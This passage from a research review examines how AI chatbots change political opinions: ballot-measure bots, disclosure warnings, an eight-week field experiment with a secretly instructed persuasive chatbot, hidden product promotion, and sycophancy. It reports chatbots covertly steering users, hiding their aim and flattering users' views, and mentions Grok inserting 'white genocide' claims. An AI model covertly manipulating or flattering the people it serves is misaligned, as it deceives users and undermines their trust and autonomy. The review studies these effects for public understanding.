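Ash and colleagues describe these as imprecise null results. Only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each measure, so the experiment could easily have missed a swing as large as those in the persuasion studies. The minimum wage measure lost by 51% to 49%, so switching fewer than 2 in every 100 voters from no to yes would have passed it.

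Even with a larger sample, the experiment would only compare a chatbot with a document containing the same official information, while many voters would otherwise read nothing. A neutral chatbot might also move some people towards yes and others towards no, leaving the total unchanged. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* offers some evidence of this. In its experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, those who used an AI voter guide reported choosing candidates who matched their own policy views more closely than did voters who used their preferred source of election information. If voters start with different views, closer matches would move their choices in different directions.

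BallotBot's participants had not chosen the chatbot either, but they could return to it during the following week. Only about 14% did, even though the tool was free and neutral, a real vote was approaching, and they had received a reminder with a link. Those who returned were on average nearly five years older than those who didn't, and they scored 9 percentage points higher on the second quiz. The chatbot may have taught them something, or people who return to read about a ballot measure may be the kind who do well on quizzes.

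### What people believe about the chatbot

People who choose a conversation also have some idea of what they are talking to. In most experiments, participants don't know who owns the chatbot or what its purpose is, and they may assume it is neutral. Researchers have tested what happens when participants know or suspect that it isn't.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the chat, some read that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger version of the message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

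In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned participants that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning didn't mention a party. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed some of their 1,500 British participants a label identifying the chatbot as AI. Others saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

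| What participants learned before the chat | Study | Reduction in opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detectable |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, with the photograph | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| AI can be told to persuade and may be one-sided | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| This chatbot's instructions are to persuade you | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |

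The plain label had no effect because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including at least 98% of those who saw no label. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but it does not require them to reveal what a chatbot is meant to achieve.

The percentages in the table are rough because none of the three studies had a group without a persuasive conversation. Some of the change they measured might have happened anyway, in which case the warnings removed a larger share of the change caused by the conversations than the table shows. The reductions in Orchinik and Rand's experiments were also small in absolute terms, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first and 3.2 in the second, and the second was only borderline statistically significant.

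Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling conspiracy believers the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly make it less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. A person who suspects a chatbot of bias can still accept that a particular piece of evidence is wrong, but has good reason to wonder what the chatbot left out of its case for a policy.

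Participants who received a warning stayed engaged. After the message with the photograph, they wrote and argued more, and the share who completely abandoned their original belief fell from 34% to 22%. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also wrote slightly more messages when they knew the chatbot's purpose. But these people had already agreed to a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about bias made participants 0.20 SD less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so suspicion may also reduce the number of people who start a conversation.

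Besides being more interested in politics, people who ask a chatbot about an election probably trust AI more than people who don't. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, so this trust may offset some of the resistance that comes from politically engaged users' strong opinions. It isn't clear which matters more.

A campaign's own chatbot would reach a different audience than a general assistant like ChatGPT, especially if the campaign had to disclose its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required every participant to complete two rounds of conversation, so they could not measure how many people would have refused. If disclosure halved both the effect on those who talked and the number who agreed to talk, the campaign's total effect would fall to a quarter of what it was without disclosure.

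## What happened in eight weeks of ordinary use?

People who spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income barely changed those views. Four in ten never saw the chatbot bring up the subject, and the others mostly saw a sentence or two about it in a conversation about something else.

Velez and colleagues ran this experiment to study influence that doesn't depend on finding people to talk to. A company with a popular chatbot already has millions of users, and it could change the chatbot's instructions without telling them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was blatant, and the researchers wanted to know how much a subtler attempt could achieve.

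### A chatbot built for the study

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants used a chatbot platform that the researchers had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads, voice conversations and a phone version. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could ask it for a summary of their preferences and add it to the new platform.

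For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instructions about basic income. The researchers paid participants to complete weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it. Participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale and ended higher than their trust in AI in general.

In early August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The hidden-persuasion group of 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely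 to explain the results.

Basic income was meant to be an easy subject for hidden persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It is also relevant to many everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. An AI company might have a reason to promote it, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied such payments as a response to job losses from AI.

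Under its secret instructions, the chatbot was to mention basic income briefly, no more than once in a conversation, and only where the subject fitted. A second AI model checked the mentions, and if one at the end of a reply seemed forced, the software deleted the paragraph containing it before the user saw it.

### How often did the subject come up?

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to see the chatbot mention basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page. By the end of the experiment, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. Velez and colleagues estimate that it would have taken 11 more weeks to reach as many people without these changes.

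The group had 92,308 conversations, about eight per person per week. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of them, or just over two per person in eight weeks. In some of these, it hardly argued its side. When it was supposed to oppose the policy, it often described the benefits before expressing any doubt. Software identified an average of 1.2 conversations per person in which the chatbot actually argued its side, and it found none for 56% of the group.

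The chatbot worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it. The table shows effects only for people who initially held the opposite view.

| | Chatbot argued for basic income | Chatbot argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the subject mentioned | 65% | 56% |
| Average number of conversations that mentioned it | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Effect of hidden persuasion | 0.057 SD | 0.022 SD |
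| Effect of one open conversation | 0.22 SD | 0.42 SD |

In open conversation, supporters of basic income were easier to persuade than opponents. The hidden arguments seem to have persuaded supporters less than opponents, perhaps because supporters saw fewer of them, although chance could explain a difference that small. Most participants supported basic income at the start, so nearly two-thirds of the group used the version of the chatbot that argued less often. A sample with more opponents might have produced a somewhat larger average effect.

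Most political subjects would offer even fewer opportunities for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company that wanted to change opinions on abortion this way would have to wait a long time for most users to bring it up, or raise the subject unprompted, as Grok did.

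### Small effects, and how certain they are

The hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues compare this smaller effect to that of a campaign advertisement on how favourably people view a candidate.

The plausible range for the hidden effect runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD. The effect counts as statistically significant because the researchers had decided in advance to test only for movement towards the chatbot's side. A test for movement in either direction would fall on the usual threshold for significance. They also asked one of their basic income questions in seven weekly surveys during the experiment, and found no detectable effect in any week and no sign of growth over time. The evidence that the hidden arguments had any effect is therefore weak, but there is strong evidence that any effect was small, since even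 the top of the range is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The results of the imaginary referendum are less reassuring. The hidden persuasion's 1-point shift has a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. That rules out a shift close to the open conversation's 21 points, but not one of 3 points, which would decide many close votes.

The open conversation was also less persuasive among these registered voters than in an earlier test, in which the researchers assigned 1,000 people from Prolific to a conversation about basic income or an unrelated subject. The effect was 0.36 SD among the voters, compared with 0.56 SD for DeepSeek and 0.82 SD for Claude in the earlier test. The Prolific participants may have been easier to persuade. Or the voters may have settled on an answer because the researchers had been asking them about basic income for weeks. If so, the repeated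 questions probably made the hidden arguments less effective too.

### Why was the gap so large?

Part of the tenfold gap arose because many people never received the hidden argument. Allowing for this, the estimated effect on people who did is 0.068 SD. This may be slightly too high, because the calculation attributes the whole effect to them. Some others saw the chatbot mention basic income without clearly taking a side, and they may also have been influenced a little.

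Forgetting could explain some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have read the argument weeks before the survey. To examine this, they looked at people who had recently written something that could have led the chatbot to mention basic income.

| Final survey respondents | Effect of assignment | Effect on those reached |
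|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.034 SD | 0.068 SD |
| Had an opening in the last seven days | 0.059 SD | 0.087 SD |
| Had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |

The pattern fits what follow-up surveys have shown about how quickly persuasion fades, but it is weak evidence. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. A recent opening also doesn't mean that the chatbot made an argument. In a related analysis, it mentioned basic income in only 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. People also had limited time to forget what they had read. Nearly half of those who ever saw the subject mentioned first saw it in the last three weeks or so, after the researchers had changed the platform.

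The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. The average participant had just over two conversations that mentioned basic income. Those passages came to roughly 120 words in eight weeks, a little more than half of what people in the open conversation read in one sitting. In single-conversation experiments, persuasion depends heavily on how many facts the chatbot can offer, and there isn't room for many in 54 words. Users also have little reason to object to a passing mention, so the chatbot rarely gets to answer objections.

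Together, these explanations could account for the whole gap. Among people with an opening in the last day, the effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect, from a typical mention about a quarter as long. Hidden arguments would then be no weaker, word for word, than open ones. This is only a rough guide, because the plausible range for the 0.14 SD estimate is about 0.04 to 0.24.

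### Did more openings lead to more persuasion?

The researchers also tested whether people who gave the chatbot more openings to bring up basic income changed their views more. People who heard many arguments might differ in other ways from people who heard few, so the researchers compared participants by how many openings they were predicted to give. To predict this, they replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks, before any persuasion had begun, with the secret instructions added to see how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to hear an average of 1.87 arguments during the experiment, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more than those of the lower group.

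Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message did little to persuade the people who received it, but the experiment couldn't distinguish a small effect of each extra argument from no effect. If 1.2 arguments per person produced an effect of 0.034 SD, each argument was worth about 0.03 SD on average. The people with the most openings heard only about one more argument than those with the fewest, so they should have moved about 0.03 SD further. The plausible range for that difference was several times wider than 0.03 SD. To find out whether repeated arguments add up, researchers would need much larger differences in how many arguments people hear.

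### A hidden instruction that worked better

A test during the first four weeks helps to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having few opportunities to persuade. For conversations about social media and mental health, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue to a random half of the participants that social media is beneficial, and to give the other half a balanced account. They then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. As in the main experiment, participants didn't know about the instructions.

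People who talked with the one-sided chatbot ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those who got the balanced account. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later, and between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in the surveys five to eight weeks after the first measurement. After about nine weeks, it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable.

The immediate effect in the social media test was about five times that of the eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income, so hiding the chatbot's aim doesn't by itself make persuasion fail. Persuasion works much better when the user is already discussing the subject. The effect was less than half that of the open conversation about basic income, but the two aren't directly comparable because their comparison groups did different things. In the social media test, the comparison group read arguments for both sides, including the benefits that the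 one-sided chatbot was promoting, while the comparison group for the open conversation chatted about autumn.

The change came mainly from two of the five questions, on whether heavy social media use harms young people and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Agreement with the statement about scientists was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. Support for banning children under 16 from social media never changed detectably. People seem to have changed their minds about the evidence but not about the ban.

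*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier laboratory study, also found that people can be influenced by a slant they don't know about. Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a model that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral, and then gave opinions or made decisions. There too, the researchers chose the topics, so participants didn't have to bring up politics themselves for the model's slant to appear in its answers.

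### Did users notice?

Some users sensed that something was wrong. Compared with the control group, people in the hidden-persuasion group agreed more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (by 0.113 SD each). These differences equal about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and all four were only just statistically significant after a correction for testing several questions at once.

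People's behavior changed less than what they said. The hidden-persuasion group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot just as much. But the researchers were paying participants to keep using it, whereas ordinary users can switch freely to a competitor, so the experiment couldn't show whether dissatisfied users would have left.

People who had the openly persuasive conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher on bias, than people who chatted about autumn. The hidden arguments had about a tenth as much effect on opinions as the open persuasion, and raised about a tenth as much suspicion. If a company made its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, users would probably notice the persuasion more.

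Open persuasion might also make the chatbot less pleasant to use. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages to which the chatbot had replied with a hidden argument, and generated a new reply to each using the instructions for open persuasion. They scored both replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. The hidden version scored 0.41 SD higher on average. When the new reply didn't mention basic income, there was no difference, which suggests that the open argument itself lowered the score.

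A reputation for bias could also make people trust a company less. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed people messages about ChatGPT's political bias, and the strongest one reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD. If a company's hidden persuasion became public, news stories could similarly reduce trust among many more people than had noticed the persuasion themselves.

Outsiders also have a good chance of detecting this kind of persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's replies. The ordinary chatbot argued against the user's view of basic income with fewer than 1% of people, compared with 44% in the hidden-persuasion group. Researchers who regularly sent a chatbot the same questions about jobs and money could notice if it suddenly began recommending a policy. Detection would be harder if the chatbot tailored its arguments to each user's views, as it did in this experiment, because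 researchers would need test accounts with different political histories.

### Could a company do better or worse?

Several features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion look more effective than it would usually be. Opinions on basic income should be easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election. The researchers also gave users economic news and suggested topics that led towards basic income. Without these, fewer people would have heard the argument.

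Paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week increased the number of conversations but may have made them less natural. Someone who needs two more chats to earn $4 may ask a couple of quick questions and leave. People who use a chatbot because they want help might write less often but at greater length, and read the replies more carefully.

Other features of the experiment may have made hidden persuasion look weaker than a determined company could make it. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. They didn't train a model to be more persuasive, although such training had increased the effect in earlier experiments, and they didn't steer its web searches towards biased sources. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasiveness as the "easy" part and getting people's attention as the difficult one. Training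 the model to persuade would not have affected the 40% of users for whom the subject never came up. But it might have increased the effect on the rest, since even the people who received the hidden argument changed their views much less than those in the open conversation.

Weak models are not a convincing explanation for the small effect, since both models changed opinions substantially in the Prolific test. Chen and colleagues also found Claude models the most persuasive of the seven they compared. However, only 28% of participants ever switched to Claude during the eight weeks, so most of the hidden arguments probably came from DeepSeek, which was the less persuasive of the two in the Prolific test.

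Participants also knew they were in a study and had read in the consent form that they might see persuasive information. Orchinik and Rand found that their general warning about AI persuasion worked about as well as one that also included which side the chatbot would argue, so even the consent form's vague notice could have made people more resistant. But participants read it weeks before the persuasion began, while those in the warning experiments read theirs just before the conversation. Everyone in the eight-week study also read the same form, so it can't easily explain why one group changed its views ten times as much as another.

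The researchers planned another survey four weeks after the experiment, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. An effect of 0.034 SD would have been almost impossible to track as it faded. Cancelling the survey also meant they didn't measure how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. If most of that effect disappeared within a month, as in earlier studies of political opinions, the long-term difference between the two kinds of persuasion would be smaller than the tenfold gap in the final survey.

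### Hidden steering, campaign chatbots and voting advice

The experiment is most informative about a company that secretly instructs a general-purpose chatbot to promote one political view, but it doesn't match that case exactly. The chatbot in the experiment always argued against the user's opinion, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. A company that wanted the policy to pass would argue for it with everyone, including people who already supported it, so its average effect on public opinion would probably be smaller than the 0.057 SD found among opponents.

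Campaigns that use chatbots openly can start with the issue they want to discuss instead of waiting for an opening, but voters can ignore their messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published shortly before the 2026 midterms, reported that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The eight-week experiment didn't measure how many voters would reply to such messages. For those who do, the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation is a better guide than the 0.034 SD effect of the hidden arguments, although people who answer a campaign's message may be easier or harder to persuade than people who are paid to talk.

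The experiment also provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot for political advice, because asking gives the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied people who wanted a recommendation, but for a book. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants.

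| How participants chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 27% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 41% |

The chatbot was less effective when it hid its aim, but participants still chose sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than with the neutral chatbot. Only 15% of participants who used the chatbot that hid its aim said they noticed any bias. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer participants chose to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so most of those who had wanted the book still did.

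Choosing a free book matters much less than voting, and readers seldom have a strong opinion about a book they have never heard of. Anthropic found that some voters ask Claude for help with judicial races and ballot measures, and many of them probably don't have strong opinions beforehand either. A slanted answer to their questions could have a larger effect than a passing remark about basic income, even if very few people ask.

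The experiment's timing also limits what it can show about elections. The final survey closed on 1 October, nearly five weeks before the midterms. During the eight weeks, only 0.74% of conversations on the platform were about those elections, close to the share Anthropic found on Claude in late September. By Election Day, the share on Claude had risen about tenfold. A chatbot with secret instructions about a candidate or ballot measure would therefore have had far more opportunities to act on them in the last days of the campaign than at any time during the experiment.

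## Do repeated conversations add up over months?

Nobody has yet measured what months of openly persuasive conversations with a chatbot do to people's political views. The longest political experiment with repeated exposure lasted eight weeks, and its hidden arguments had no growing effect from week to week. The longest follow-up reached ten months, but participants had talked with the chatbot only once. Other trials of regular chatbot use have lasted up to about a month and mostly measured loneliness, trust and attachment.

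Repeated conversations could add up, each shifting a person's views further. The effect could also level off if people forget as much between conversations as each new one adds. Or people could begin to resist because they have heard the arguments before or noticed that the chatbot always takes the same side.

### A simple model

Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month. In the simplest model, the shift in their attitude is whatever remains of last month's shift plus a new push:

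shift after this conversation = retention × shift after the last one + new push

Assume that each push is 10 points on a 100-point scale and that 40% of the shift remains after a month, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for single conversations. The first conversation moves the person 10 points. A month later 4 points are left, and the second conversation raises the shift to 14. The third raises it to 15.6 and the fourth to 16.2. The shift stops growing when a month's forgetting cancels out the push:

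settled shift = push ÷ (1 − retention) = 10 ÷ 0.6 = 16.7 points

Just before the next conversation, 40% of that is left, or 6.7 points. A year of monthly conversations therefore moves a person only about two-thirds further than a single one, and most of the extra movement comes from the second and third. Repetition makes a bigger difference to how long the effect lasts. Three months after a single conversation, less than a point would remain, whereas someone who keeps talking to the chatbot every month never drops below 6.7 points once the shift has levelled off.

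More frequent conversations leave less time to forget. If people have one every week and forget at the same rate, about 80% of the shift remains from one conversation to the next, and the total settles at about 49 points. Someone who started at 40 on the scale would end up at 89. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the model's assumptions fail when conversations are frequent.

### Where the assumptions could fail

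In the model, every push is equally strong. But a second conversation about the same policy will repeat many facts from the first, so it would persuade less if people are persuaded mainly by new information. People who have already moved also have less room left to move on the scale. Suspicion could weaken the pushes further. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion by 46%. If regular users became equally wary on their own, a push of 10 points would shrink to 5.4, and the settled shift would fall from 16.7 points to 9.

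Attempts to persuade could even backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that, among 336 participants, some with extreme views seemed to become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. This evidence is weak because it comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations.

Repetition can also make a claim more convincing. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rate a statement as more accurate when they have encountered it before, sometimes even when they know enough to reject it. A chatbot might therefore be more persuasive if it repeats a fact, even though the listener learns nothing new.

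Retention isn't constant either, since Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% of the effect after about ten months. If 14% of each conversation's effect is permanent, each one adds a lasting 1.4 points, and the total keeps growing. The shift would be 16.2 points instead of 15.6 after three conversations, but about 29 points instead of 16.7 after twelve. Whether conversations add up over a year therefore depends heavily on this small remainder, which researchers have measured only after single conversations.

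Finally, the model assumes that every conversation shifts the person's attitude in the same direction. Suppose two equally persuasive chatbots take turns, one arguing for a policy one month and the other against it the next. The person's attitude would swing about 7 points to either side of where it started, and the effects would never accumulate.

### Studies with repeated conversations

The study that comes closest to repeated persuasion is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 3,080 conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept to one topic and one of four AI models throughout. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message and continue for ten turns. The researchers told the chatbot to point out fallacies in the participant's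 arguments and never to let them change the subject.

After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

Carrillo and colleagues describe the data without estimating how much the chatbots persuaded people, and the design would make that difficult. The study had no group without these conversations, so a change over the four weeks could have come from the news or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Participants rated out of 100 how much each conversation changed their opinion, but not in which direction, so adding up four ratings doesn't give a total shift. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those who disliked arguing with a chatbot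 may have been the first to leave. The data could still show whether people feel less influenced by the fourth conversation than by the first.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied advice instead of persuasion. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that had no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

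With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot (by 0.19 SD), thought it more competent (0.15 SD) and became more willing to follow its advice (0.08 SD). These increases appeared in all three groups. The researchers attribute them to repeated exposure, but everyone had five sessions, so the study had no group with fewer sessions for comparison. The topic also changed from day to day, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better than others.

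A longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), did include political conversations. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed emotional and personal subjects, and others debated British policy. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship. They measured participants' well-being and feelings about the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone's views on the policies changed.

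The study does show that a person's responses to the same chatbot can move in opposite directions over time. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people's sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions. A persuasive chatbot could similarly become less interesting while its users grow more attached to it, and nobody knows which change would affect their opinions more.

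### Why comparing heavy and light users doesn't measure dose

Comparing people who use a chatbot a lot with people who use it a little is also difficult, as a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not political views.

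Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk more to ChatGPT as a result, and adjusting for starting scores can't account for that. The assigned version also affected use, with people spending 6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

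The same problem would arise with political opinions. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on opinions, but people who follow politics use it for 20 minutes a day and everyone else uses it for five. During a campaign, the news moves the first group 6 points towards a policy and the second group 2 points. The heavier users have moved 4 points further, and a researcher could easily mistake this for the effect of 15 extra minutes a day with the chatbot.

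Velez and colleagues found larger effects of hidden persuasion among people who had used their platform most before the persuasion began. This comparison has a similar weakness, since heavy users may differ from others in how easily they are persuaded. Most of the differences between groups could also have been due to chance.

A trial that randomly assigns how long people use AI avoids these problems. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. The difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the break, although only 442 people answered that survey. The result applies only to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and it measures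 the effect of losing a general assistant, not of hearing repeated arguments.

### How could researchers randomize persuasive conversations?

Researchers could recruit people for six monthly conversations and randomly assign them to have none, one, three or all six about a policy, with the chatbot always arguing for the same side. The other conversations would be about neutral subjects, so that everyone spent the same time with the chatbot. The persuasive conversations would come last, so that every group that had any would finish on the same day and no group would have had longer to forget.

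The table shows the expected shift just after the final conversation under each possibility described above, in points on a 100-point scale. It assumes that the first push is always 10 points.

| What happens between and during conversations | One conversation | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 40% of the shift remains each month | 10 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| 14% of each push is permanent and the rest fades quickly | 10 | 16.2 | 20.7 |
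| 40% remains each month, but each push is half as strong as the last | 10 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

Three conversations would be enough to identify the patterns in the first and last rows. The two middle rows would still be close together after six conversations, but a later survey could tell them apart. Six months after the final conversation, almost nothing would remain if people lose 60% of the shift every month, but 8.4 points would remain if 14% of the shift from each conversation is permanent.

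Dropout would be the main threat, since people who dislike the chatbot's arguments would have more reason to leave the group that hears them six times. Zhao and colleagues also had to deal with dropout, and had their control group give up AI for one day partly to keep it similar in both groups. Kirk and colleagues came close to testing repetition by running a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. But they didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so they couldn't attribute the differences to the extra conversations.

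Such an experiment would still pay people to talk with the chatbot. Researchers could learn about ordinary users by sending randomly chosen people reminders to discuss a policy with a chatbot they already use. Many would ignore the reminders, so the study would need far more participants.

### What could months of use change?

Months of use could change how people regard a chatbot, most obviously how much they trust it, and this could make its later arguments more or less persuasive. In the eight-week experiment, trust in the chatbot rose slightly before the persuasion began. The hidden arguments then moved participants who trusted it by 0.060 SD and those who did not by 0.021 SD, but chance could easily explain that difference.

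Trust may also start so high that it has little room to grow. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. The assistant had always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no clear difference. Reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

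People rarely get such clear evidence of whether a chatbot answered a political question correctly. A user who asks whether a tax cut will pay for itself may not find out for years, if ever. People might therefore keep trusting a chatbot that misleads them about politics, but the experiment did not test this, since it used questions with clear answers and lasted for only five conversations.

A chatbot that remembers its users could also tailor its arguments better over time, but there is little evidence for this so far. Kirk and colleagues' participants clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it made no difference to how appealing they found the chatbot. In the advice study, the chatbots with personal information were no better at building closeness, and at first people were less willing to follow their advice. People did reveal more about themselves as the days went by, especially to the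 chatbot with memory. After a year, a chatbot might know much more about a user than either study could tell it, but nobody has tested whether that would make it more persuasive.

People might also come to rely on a chatbot in place of other sources. In a three-week study of chatbots that affirmed users' views, participants ended up nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Rani and colleagues found signs of dependence in 67 people who spent a month judging whether news items were real with help from a chatbot. Participants did better with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small, and people judged only a few items at a time.

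If people also discussed politics with a chatbot instead of with friends, they might hear fewer opposing arguments, and more of each conversation's effect on their views might last. This is conjecture, because none of these studies measured political views.

A chatbot that agrees with its users would instead push them further towards what they already think. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that models change their political stance when users state an opinion, or merely an identity from which the model can guess one. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often agree more when they have context from earlier interactions. Users may welcome this agreement. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, when given a choice of response styles, preferred the affirming chatbot because it made them feel understood.

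A small effect could matter if it were repeated often enough. Suppose that agreeable answers move each user half a point towards their own side every week, and that 80% of the accumulated shift remains from one week to the next. Each user's shift would level off at about 2.5 points, leaving two opposing parties 5 points further apart. No experiment has measured whether agreeable political answers move people at all, so the half point is only an illustration.

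## How did social media research move from the lab to the field?

The fear that agreeable chatbots could drive political parties apart resembles an older fear about social media. Researchers first studied the older fear by showing people partisan programmes in laboratories and surveys, and by comparing the opinions of people with different media habits. From 2017, they ran larger experiments on Twitter and Facebook. Most political effects were small, and opinions, feelings towards the other side and knowledge of the news often changed in different ways. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving Facebook made people think worse of other ethnic groups, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

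### The echo chamber hypothesis

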